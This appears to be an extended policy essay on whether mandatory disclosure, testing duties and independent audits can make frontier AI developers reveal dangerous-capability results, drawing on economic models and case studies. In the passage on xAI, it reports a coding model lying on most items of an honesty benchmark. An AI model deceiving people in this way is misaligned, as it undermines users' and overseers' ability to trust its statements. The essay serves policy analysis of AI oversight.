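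Now suppose that half the developers at each level have never run the tests and so have nothing to show. Levels 4 and 5 speak first, as before, if they have results. The silent group then consists of the 50 untested developers, whose average level is 3, and the 30 tested ones at levels 1, 2 and 3. Its average is 2.625, so level 3 speaks too. That leaves the 50 untested developers and 20 tested ones at levels 1 and 2, with an average of

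(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 70 ≈ 2.57

The process stops here because buyers value silent developers at 2.57, so a developer at level 2 would lose by disclosing its level. This hurts untested developers, since buyers would value them at 3 if they could distinguish them from developers that are hiding their results.

Requiring every developer to state truthfully whether it had run the tests could restart the unraveling. The 20 tested developers could no longer pass as untested, so those at level 2 would publish their results, and buyers would infer the rest. The law would not have to require publication of the results themselves, provided that the other conditions for unraveling held.

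Economists have found many ways for those conditions to fail. Hotz and Xiao list earlier models in which disclosure is costly, buyers do not fully understand it, or buyers doubt that the information exists. In their own model, even a high-quality firm may also stay silent when disclosure is free. Two firms sell products that differ in style as well as quality. If one proves that its quality is high, some customers may see the two products as closer substitutes and choose on price, so both firms earn less than when customers were unsure. This could happen between two AI developers whose models have similar abilities, but nobody seems to have shown that it does.

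Trade associations' behaviour also fits the theory poorly. If most firms gain from openness, an industry has little reason to fight a disclosure law. Yet Hotz and Xiao report that American used-car dealers lobbied successfully against one in 1976, that restaurants opposed hygiene grades in 1998, and that hospitals opposed mandatory reports of serious medical errors in 2000. Trade associations may, however, object to a rule's cost or to a crude measure. The restaurants, for example, complained that a single letter grade would depend on individual inspectors' subjective decisions.

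### Can outsiders verify the results?

Unraveling requires developers to prove their claims, but a system card is mostly the developer's own account. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. It found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. Only some companies let outside evaluators assess a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions will score too well.

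With dangerous-capability tests, the worry is usually that a score understates what the model can do, since a low score is reassuring. A model that fails a virology test may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have given up after a few attempts. Readers cannot tell which without knowing how hard the testers tried.

Outside researchers could repeat some of the tests on released models, but Bommasani and colleagues report that terms of service often prohibit safety research, so those who do it risk bans or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith testing. This protection would make developers' claims easier to verify without requiring them to publish anything.

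The public cannot fully verify claims about the most dangerous subjects. A full account of how testers got a model to explain the hard steps in making a pathogen would help people who want to make one. The California report proposes publishing general findings about risk but handling specific vulnerabilities more carefully, with advance notice to those who can fix them. It also suggests giving sensitive commercial information only to the government, if the government can keep it secure. Confidential checks could establish that a claim is true, but customers would have to trust the checker.

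### Do people read silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in a laboratory whether people behave as the theory predicts. In the game, one player sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a second player or stays silent. The second player guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the first earns more for a higher guess. According to the theory, the first player should reveal every number except 1, and the second should treat silence as a 1.

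The first players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and they predicted fairly accurately how the second players would react. Many second players were not suspicious enough when they saw no number and guessed too high, at least when they did not receive repeated feedback on their guesses. First players with low numbers therefore gained by withholding them, and they understood that they would.

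The same mistake would stop unraveling among the 100 developers even if all of them had results. Suppose half the buyers assume that a silent developer is average, at level 3, while the other half reason correctly. Developers at levels 1 and 2 then stay silent. The first group of buyers values them at 3 and the second at 1.5, for an average of 2.25, so a level 2 developer does better by staying silent than by disclosing its results and being valued at 2.

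Buyers of frontier AI have little opportunity to learn from experience. A diner who gets sick learns something about a restaurant that does not disclose its inspection results, but a company that buys from a developer that does not disclose its test results will probably never find out whether the developer was hiding a bad one, because the relevant accidents are rare. Professional buyers may be more suspicious than participants in laboratory experiments, however, and some can demand the test results before they sign a contract.

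A company may also stay silent because it is confident. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary grading system for restaurants, found that the better A-grade restaurants tended not to display their grade, while the weaker A restaurants and the better B restaurants tended to display theirs. The study favors the explanation that the best restaurants wanted to set themselves apart from those that needed the grade. A famous AI developer might likewise skip a disclosure without alarming anyone, which would make it harder for customers to tell what silence means.

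Actual gaps in developers' disclosures have been ambiguous in this way. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A customer could reasonably have assumed that the company was busy or the release was minor, rather than that testing had found something dangerous.

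A later dispute about Google shows how hard the inference can be even for specialists. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher notes that Google promises in its safety framework to run evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. If so, Google had results that outsiders could not see. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Based on the timing and the scores, Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

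California's SB 53 was in force by then. It requires developers to publish a transparency report for new frontier models and substantially modified versions of old ones, so a developer must first decide which of its releases qualify. When a developer publishes no report, a mandate makes the reason clearer only if outsiders can tell whether the duty applied.

### Buyers are not the people at risk

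Unraveling also works only if customers will pay more for a model they learn is safer. A law firm that wants a model to summarise contracts has little reason to pay extra for protection against someone using the model to make a pathogen.

Suppose the law firm and other customers would together pay $100,000 more for each additional level of safety. By publishing, a developer at level 5 would show customers that it is two levels above the average silent developer, and so earn $200,000 more. If publishing costs it $250,000 in staff time and help to competitors, it stays silent. Developers at lower levels have less to gain, so all 100 stay silent.

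The theory works better for risks that customers bear themselves. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than companies selling to consumers, and the three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sold mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions. A bank wants to know where the training data came from and what happens to its own data, so a supplier that answers can win the contract. This is a reason to leave such disclosures to the market, but it has little bearing on tests for bioweapons.

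Models that developers use only internally are an extreme case, because they have no customers who could punish the developer for withholding information. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems in-house for long periods to speed up their own research. Outsiders can learn about the risks of these models only if the developer volunteers the information, its employees disclose it or the law requires disclosure.

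For catastrophic risk, this third condition fails more clearly than the others, and better testing methods would not fix that. Lighter remedies, such as a public testing laboratory or requiring developers to disclose whether they ran a test, would help customers who want safety but would not give customers a reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

### What developers have disclosed

If unraveling were under way, disclosure should be spreading from the most open companies to the rest. The Transparency Index shows little sign of that. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have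 little incentive to earn a high one.

The fall from 2024 to 2025 is partly due to changes in method. The researchers changed the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use. In 2024 the companies submitted their own reports, but in 2025 several declined, and the researchers had to gather the information for six of them, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it withheld both figures in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

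The index also measures openness in general, including on matters such as data workers and carbon emissions, so a company could score well and still build a dangerous model. For severe risks, it is more useful to look at the subjects on which companies disclose least, as Bommasani and colleagues do with the 2024 edition. On average, companies earned 47% of the available transparency points for risks, 31% for measures against those risks, 32% for data sources, and 15% for the effects of their models after release. The California report and the index share several contributors, including Rishi Bommasani, so the report is not an independent check on the index.

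The gap between 47% and 31% fits the earlier distinction between results and conduct. Companies are more willing to describe a danger than to show what they did about it. The report finds a similar gap in security, where it is unclear whether leading developers use some known protections for model weights, such as strict access controls and monitoring for insider threats. The report also says developers should explain how long and how deeply outside evaluators examined the model before release, who paid them, and whether the developer limited what they could reveal.

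Effects after release scored lowest, partly because nobody has the information. A developer that gives away its model weights cannot see what people do with them. The report therefore suggests turning to the companies that host models, which could publish how many people download or use each one. Even a strict duty on such a developer would produce little information.

Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies more open about many of the subjects they disclose least. Their data support that for the large developers, whose scores have mostly fallen. But the index began only in 2023, and the California, New York and European rules could change what companies publish in the coming years, whether or not customers ask for it.

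### Does mandatory disclosure work?

Voluntary disclosure falls short, but a mandate would not necessarily make anyone safer. For years, the best evidence that a mandate could do so came from restaurants in Los Angeles. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

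Jin and Leslie combined inspection records and sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants with hospital admissions across California. They found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which suggests that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens and not just more generous inspectors.

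Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, so restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Hygiene improved almost as much in those cities as where display was mandatory. A supporter of unraveling could take this as evidence that a standard, trustworthy card is enough and that requiring its display adds little, but Jin and Leslie caution that these restaurants probably expected display to become mandatory soon.

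Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades in the years after the finding on illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates it identified. But when the paper extended the hospital data from five years to 26, covering most of the period from 1983 to 2009, the effect disappeared.

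Ho and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades arrived, and illness was falling across the region as the outbreak subsided. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, they found the same apparent benefit. Second, the original model assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend in the comparison areas, when one was falling and the other rising. With Southern California as the comparison, the original model implied that grades cut admissions by about a quarter. Without that assumption, the estimate was close to zero.

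In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California. They conceded that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California alone. They wrote that this might be because the Los Angeles rule also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

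The re-analysis does not prove that the grades did nothing for health. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues explained that the better methods lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. On the fairest reading, customers probably responded to the grades, but nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

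This is sobering for AI because restaurant grades had advantages that a system card lacks when the danger is a pathogen that kills strangers. A public inspector awarded the grade, every restaurant used the same format, and customers saw it just before they chose where to eat. Those customers were also the people who would get sick.

### Who reads the disclosures?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the broadest case against disclosure laws. They argue that such a law works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each step often fails. Most people do not read the terms of a mortgage or a software licence, and every new disclosure competes with the others for their attention. Legislators still like disclosure because it costs the state little and offends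 few people, so it can replace a rule that would have helped.

Ho and colleagues describe them as the toughest sceptics of disclosure, and report that even they once treated the Los Angeles grades as a successful case of simplification. They later expressed doubts about the 20% figure. Other studies that Ho and colleagues review found mixed results. Report cards on nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was minimal. Report cards on heart surgery made society worse off, because hospitals became more selective about their patients. A developer under similar pressure could favour tests on which its model is likely to look safe.

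The critique is almost certainly right about ordinary AI users. Few people who ask a chatbot for a recipe will read a long system card first, and those who do cannot judge whether a biology test was hard enough. SB 53 would fail if it depended on consumers to compare developers' catastrophic-risk assessments.

Its defenders can reply that the public does not have to read these documents as long as someone reads them on its behalf. Bommasani and colleagues expect journalists, academics and advocacy groups to do much of this reading, since they are often the first to notice harm from a technology. Governments can use the same documents to decide which developers to investigate and whether stricter rules are needed. Daniel Ho, the first author of the restaurant re-analysis, was also a senior adviser to the California report. The two roles are consistent, because an expert can use a report that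 a diner choosing a restaurant would ignore.

Competitors are also well placed to assess a developer's reported test results. A rival that has run a similar test will notice an implausible score sooner than a journalist would, and it has a commercial reason to point it out. But it may stay quiet if its own tests have the same weakness, or if it fears a scandal would damage the whole industry.

There is some evidence that experts scrutinize the safety documents developers publish. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity and said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the stricter safeguards were meant only for models that also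 had long-range autonomy. Because the documents were public, two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, could read them for themselves, and they concluded that the wording was clear.

Nobody had the authority to settle that argument before OpenAI released the model. Some scholars call the danger "transparency washing", meaning that the pursuit of openness replaces change. The California report recommends publishing to clear standards and planning in advance how officials will act on what they learn. A law written for expert readers can also require different documents from one written for consumers. Restaurant customers need a letter grade in the window, but an evaluator needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, how long the testers worked and what help they gave the model. A regulator may need the passages that the developer removed from the public copy.

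## When a duty to disclose reduces testing

Experts can learn from a safety document only if the developer ran the tests, and a duty to publish may lead it to run fewer. A developer has less to gain from testing if it must publish even the bad results.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will decline to test its product and disclose the result only if disclosure is mandatory. Tests are free in their model, so without a disclosure law, buyers don't believe a seller who claims not to have tested. A seller with a bad result would say the same thing. Buyers therefore read silence as bad news, and unraveling pushes the seller to test and publish. Under a disclosure law that everyone obeys, a seller with no published result must not have tested. Buyers then treat its product as average, so the seller can skip testing without looking suspicious.

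Matthews and Postlewaite also found that buyers are not always better off knowing a product's quality, for example in some markets where the information arrives after the firm has decided what to produce. This finding matters less for AI, because a developer can still add safeguards or cancel a release after testing a finished model.

### When tests cost money

Dangerous-capability tests cost money. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that must pay to find out how much harm their products will do to customers. The cost of a test differs between firms, and each firm knows its own. Customers know the average risk but cannot see whether a firm has tested. A firm that has a result can prove it. The paper also assumes that the state can, at least sometimes, find out whether a firm is withholding a result. A private auditor might fail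 to do this, but the state can compel testimony under oath.

In a simplified version with AI developers, each model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A developer earns 120 if customers know its model is safe, 60 if they know it is dangerous, and 90 if they have no information. If the law requires developers to publish test results, a test gives the developer an even chance of earning 120 or 60, for an average of 90. It already earns 90 without the test, so no developer pays for one.

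Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the developers test. Those with good results publish them. The silent developers are the untested half, who would earn 90 if customers could identify them, and the quarter of all developers that found a danger, who would earn 60. Customers cannot tell them apart, so every silent developer earns

(½ × 90 + ¼ × 60) ÷ ¾ = 80

A developer that tests now has an even chance of earning 120, if it publishes good news, or 80, if it hides bad news. The average is 100, 20 more than an untested developer earns, so developers test if it costs them less than 20. If testing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40, half of developers test, as assumed.

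| Rule | Developers that test | Models publicly known to be safe | Models publicly known to be dangerous | Average testing cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish only | None | None | None | 0 |
| Voluntary disclosure | Half | A quarter | None | 5 |
| Duty to test and publish | All | Half | Half | 20 |

Average profit before testing costs is 90 under all three rules, so developers as a group gain nothing from testing. Under voluntary disclosure, each developer that tests hopes to raise its profit from 80 to 120, and those that don't test lose 10 because customers suspect them. Whether the test results are worth their cost to society depends on how people use them.

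In the full model, a test has some value to the firm even under a disclosure duty. Let π(*h*) be the firm's profit when customers know that the expected harm is *h*. The value of a test under the duty is

average of π(*h*) − π(average *h*)

In the example, a test is worth nothing under the duty because the untested developer earns 90, which is halfway between 60 and 120. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the firm can change its price once it knows the result, so a tested firm earns more on average than an untested one. If the untested developer in the example earned only 85, a test would be worth 5 under the duty.

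Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes only if the harm is below *s*, the level that customers expect from a silent firm. The value of a test is then

chance that *h* is below *s* × (average profit from publishing such a result − π(*s*))

In the example this is ½ × (120 − 80), or 20. The value is always higher than under the duty because the firm can hide bad news and because customers' suspicion of silent firms makes remaining untested less attractive.

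### Why either rule can be better

Once firms have decided whether to test, a duty to disclose lets customers learn about bad results and stops them from suspecting firms that have nothing to hide. But more firms test when disclosure is voluntary, and some of them find good news that customers would otherwise never hear. Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to test too little under a duty, because a firm seldom captures the whole benefit of the information. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Letting firms hide bad news partly makes up for this by giving them more reason to test.

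A duty to disclose raises welfare in one of their numerical examples and lowers it in another. In both, nine customers in ten value the product at 5 and the tenth values it at 7. The harm is 4 or 6, and a test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the rest. If the harm is 4 in 80% of cases, the firms with cheap tests run them under either rule. The duty then only makes firms publish bad results as well, and welfare is 0.79 with it and 0.70 without it. If the harm is 4 in only 25% of cases, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm under the duty, so no firm tests. Under voluntary disclosure a test is worth 0.218, so the firms with cheap tests run them, and welfare is slightly higher, at 0.163 compared with 0.15 under the duty. They could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

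Voluntary disclosure does better than mandatory disclosure in this model only because more good news reaches customers. When the risk is catastrophic, the public usually needs the bad news most, so the result is a weaker argument for letting AI developers choose what to publish. Secret tests could still help if developers fix the dangers they find, a possibility the model leaves out.

Adding liability changes the answer only if the liability is strict. Under the negligence rule, firms avoid liability by taking due care, so customers bear the remaining harm and still want to know the risk. Either disclosure rule can then be better. Under strict liability, customers receive full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to test, to learn how much compensation to expect to pay. If customers can reduce the harm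 by being careful, it even has a reason to publish bad results. Disclosure matters again if the firm is judgment-proof, because it can't fully compensate customers.

The model also assumes that a firm starts out knowing no more about its product's risk than its customers do. In an earlier model of Shavell's about the sale of an asset, mandatory disclosure led to the best possible outcome when buyer and seller started with the same information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that it no longer does when the seller knows more from the start. An AI developer will often suspect that its system is risky before running a formal test, from watching it during training. Polinsky and Shavell note that customers should then read a decision not to test as a bad sign, even under a disclosure duty.

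### Stricter enforcement can make it worse

Campaigners for openness in medicine want regulators to be stricter in enforcing the duty to report clinical trials. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, warn that stricter enforcement could reduce the number of trials. Tests in their model are sometimes inconclusive, so a silent firm may have found nothing. An agency inspects silent firms and sometimes discovers that a product is harmful. When that happens, the agency also learns whether the firm knew, and fines the firm if it did.

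Enforcement discourages testing in two ways. A firm that intends to hide bad results will sometimes be fined, which makes testing less valuable to it. Inspections also reassure customers, who trust a firm that reports no results more if an inspector has found nothing wrong. An untested firm then earns more, so it has less reason to test. If the fine is already high enough to make every firm report honestly, raising it has no effect because nobody pays it, but more frequent inspections can still reduce testing.

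In one numerical example, inspectors detect a harmful product 34% of the time and the fine is 990. One firm reports honestly, while another, in a different market, hides its bad results. When the detection rate rises to 36% and the fine to 1,000, the second firm stops hiding results but also stops testing. Its customer now trusts the product unless an inspector finds a problem. Total welfare falls from 1,227 to 933.

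The example shows only that such a loss is possible. Dahm and colleagues write that enforcement often raised welfare in the cases they explored, and they do not estimate how large the effect is in practice.

### Requiring the test as well

One remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure, since a firm that has to run a test cannot avoid bad news by skipping it. Polinsky and Shavell say the government should require disclosure if it could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not for toxic smoke.

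For AI, a regulator would have to specify which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and when to stop. Even choosing the tests is difficult. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by the risks that EU rules cover. It found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and none on evading human oversight or on self-replication. A regulator could not have relied on those benchmarks to cover all of the risks, though developers may have had better tests of their own.

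The effort developers put into a test is even harder to regulate. Trying a few simple prompts costs less than spending weeks testing a model with tools and extra training, and it is more likely to produce a reassuring score. A testing requirement may therefore lead developers who would have run no test to run a weak one. Similarly, in a theoretical study, *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) find that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to settle on simple pass-fail tests, and conclude that a regulator could get better information by raising the standard for a pass.

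When to stop testing matters most if a regulator can take the product off the market. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company whose regulator has a higher safety standard than its own. Tests cost nothing, and a clear result may arrive at any time, but the longer none arrives, the worse the product looks. If the regulator can watch the tests, the company may stop just before the evidence would persuade the regulator to withdraw the product. If the company could test in private, it would keep testing and hide weak signs of danger, but it would report a danger serious enough that it also wanted to withdraw the product.

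A regulator inclined to leave the product on sale can therefore be better off not observing the company's tests, provided its standard is much higher than the company's. If the two standards are close, the company tests just as much when the regulator can observe the tests, and secrecy only harms the regulator. For AI, this would be a reason to specify a minimum number of test attempts or hours in advance, so that a developer could not stop when the results suited it. Such a rule would also need enforcement. Herresthal notes that drug companies often fail to carry out the studies that regulators request after approving a drug.

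### Does this happen in AI?

These models of disclosure leave out some reasons AI developers have for testing. Developers need to know whether an AI model can find security holes, because customers may pay for that ability and an attacker might use it against the developer. They also try to get around their own safeguards to improve them. A publication duty does not remove these reasons, but they are weaker for tests with less commercial use, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

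Customers may also care much less about the danger than in the example, since most of the people at risk are strangers to them. Profit might be 91 for a model known to be safe, 89 for one known to be dangerous and 90 for an untested one. Even with half the developers testing, a test under voluntary disclosure would then be worth only about 0.67, so a disclosure duty would remove very little of the incentive to test.

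But a developer may fear the courts more than its customers. A written finding that a model could help make a weapon would be useful to anyone who later sued the developer for releasing the model. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) documents how this fear affects companies that have suffered a cyberattack. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including 23 lawyers. About half the lawyers said they normally told the outside investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because it would have to document all the mistakes. Several lawyers said part of their job before any attack was to prevent assessments that made the client's security look bad.

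This is the closest evidence of the effect, but it is only partly relevant. Most of the missing reports concerned attacks that investigators had already examined, so the companies lost the written record more than the investigation. The lawyers were also worried about lawsuits, not a duty to publish, and the threat of lawsuits can encourage testing. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a developer that runs all the standard evaluations is unlikely to be liable for negligence if someone then misuses the model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend the usual tests but be wary of a new one that could reveal a danger nobody else had looked for.

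There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer testing less because it would have to publish the results. Several recent works make the reasonable guess that developers dislike exposure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers may not want to reveal stress tests that found weak safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) expects them to be more willing to host outside assessors if less of what the assessors find becomes public. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested protecting developers from liability to encourage disclosure.

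The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the public rarely learns about tests that a developer decides not to run. For example, when OpenAI said that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, outsiders could not tell how hard it had looked for one. A developer that was avoiding the answer could have made the same statement, though nothing suggests that OpenAI was doing so.

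### How the rules combine testing and publication

SB 53 is closer to a duty to publish than a duty to test. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarises the duty as publishing the results of the risk assessments developers conduct. Any duty to test comes indirectly, from the developer's own framework. A developer could rewrite its framework to test less, but the change would be public. Revised frameworks are therefore a good place to look for signs that the law is discouraging tests.

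According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers instead send summaries to the state in confidence. This should make them more willing to assess risks candidly, though the public learns less. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold. A fine that small probably does little to discourage either testing or concealment.

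The European Union's AI Act requires the tests more directly. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model behave dangerously. Developers that sign the code of practice also promise to use at least state-of-the-art evaluations and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. The phrase "state-of-the-art" lets the standard rise as methods improve, but the regulator must be able to judge whether a developer has met it. The public is entitled to less than the regulator, because signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce severe risks.

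Anthropic (2026) proposes a fuller combination in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative plan published in June. Developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a summary of the results. An agency could seek penalties from a developer that skipped a required evaluation, and the penalties would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. The plan sets no standard for how much effort a developer must put into testing. Instead, an outside evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the developer's risk report, including how rigorous its analysis is.

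Anthropic's plan would not shield a developer from lawsuits in return for compliance, so lawyers would still have reason to worry about written findings. For cyberattacks, Schwarcz and colleagues suggest keeping investigators' working documents confidential but requiring the company to disclose specific evidence and analysis. Lawmakers could adapt this compromise. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer could not lawfully avoid written findings by skipping the tests for the four named risks, but it would still have the incentive Polinsky and Shavell describe not to investigate other dangers.

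## Conflicts of interest in self-assessment and paid audits

A developer that runs every required test and publishes every result still decides how to test and what the results mean. This is a conflict of interest, because a finding of danger can cost the developer a lot of money by delaying a release or requiring expensive safeguards.

A conflict of interest can exist without any information asymmetry. A developer could publish every question, answer and score from its biology tests but choose tests on which almost any model would look harmless. Readers would then know as much as the developer does. Experts might notice that the tests are weak, but they would have no results from a harder test because nobody had run one.

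An honest evaluator with no stake in the result can still lack the access needed to judge a model. It may want to know whether the model could help make a pathogen, while the developer provides only the public version, which refuses to discuss pathogens. The evaluator then cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. Deeper access would fix this, but if tests are chosen because they are easy, the only remedy is to let someone else choose them.

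### Where developers judge their own case

A developer assessing its own model has a conflict of interest at several points, including when it chooses the tests and when it decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. A weak attempt at elicitation is more likely to produce a reassuring score.

The developer then sets the threshold above which a result counts as dangerous. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that companies often set this threshold very high in their safety frameworks and describe vaguely how well their safeguards work. Finally, the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, which takes judgment when the results are mixed.

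Small biases compound across these four decisions, because any one wrong decision lets a dangerous model through. Suppose an impartial assessor would get each decision right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of catching a dangerous model is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If self-interest lowers the figure to 70% for each decision, without anyone lying, the chance falls to about 24%.

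A model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very costly slowdown. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. He may be right, but his assurance is also an insider's judgment, subject to the same conflict of interest as the original calls.

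A developer that assesses itself can decide when its own threshold applies, as xAI did in August 2025. It published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own.

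An exemption for coding models might be defensible, but xAI was granting it to its own product. Outsiders knew the threshold, the score and the excuse, so the dispute was not about hidden information. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The score does not show whether the newer model was really more honest or xAI had worked on it until it passed.

### Hiring an auditor moves the conflict

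An outside auditor has no model to sell, but it still has a conflict of interest if the developer selects and pays it, because it gains from keeping the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

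Evaluator shopping, in which a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator, can distort the outcome even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer must use the evaluator it is assigned, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can sound out five evaluators before hiring one, the chance that at least one of them will pass the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

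AI evaluators depend on developers for access to the next model as well as for money. Brundage and colleagues warn that this need for access may put pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could lead a developer to withdraw it. An evaluator funded entirely by donations would face the same pressure. Developers usually negotiate the terms with each evaluator separately and in confidence, and sometimes they do not name the evaluators they used.

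### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on reducing this kind of conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. The state certified the audit teams and reviewed them every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports.

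Despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Presumably, some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms, and assigned about half of them at random to new rules:

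- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

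Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, and 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

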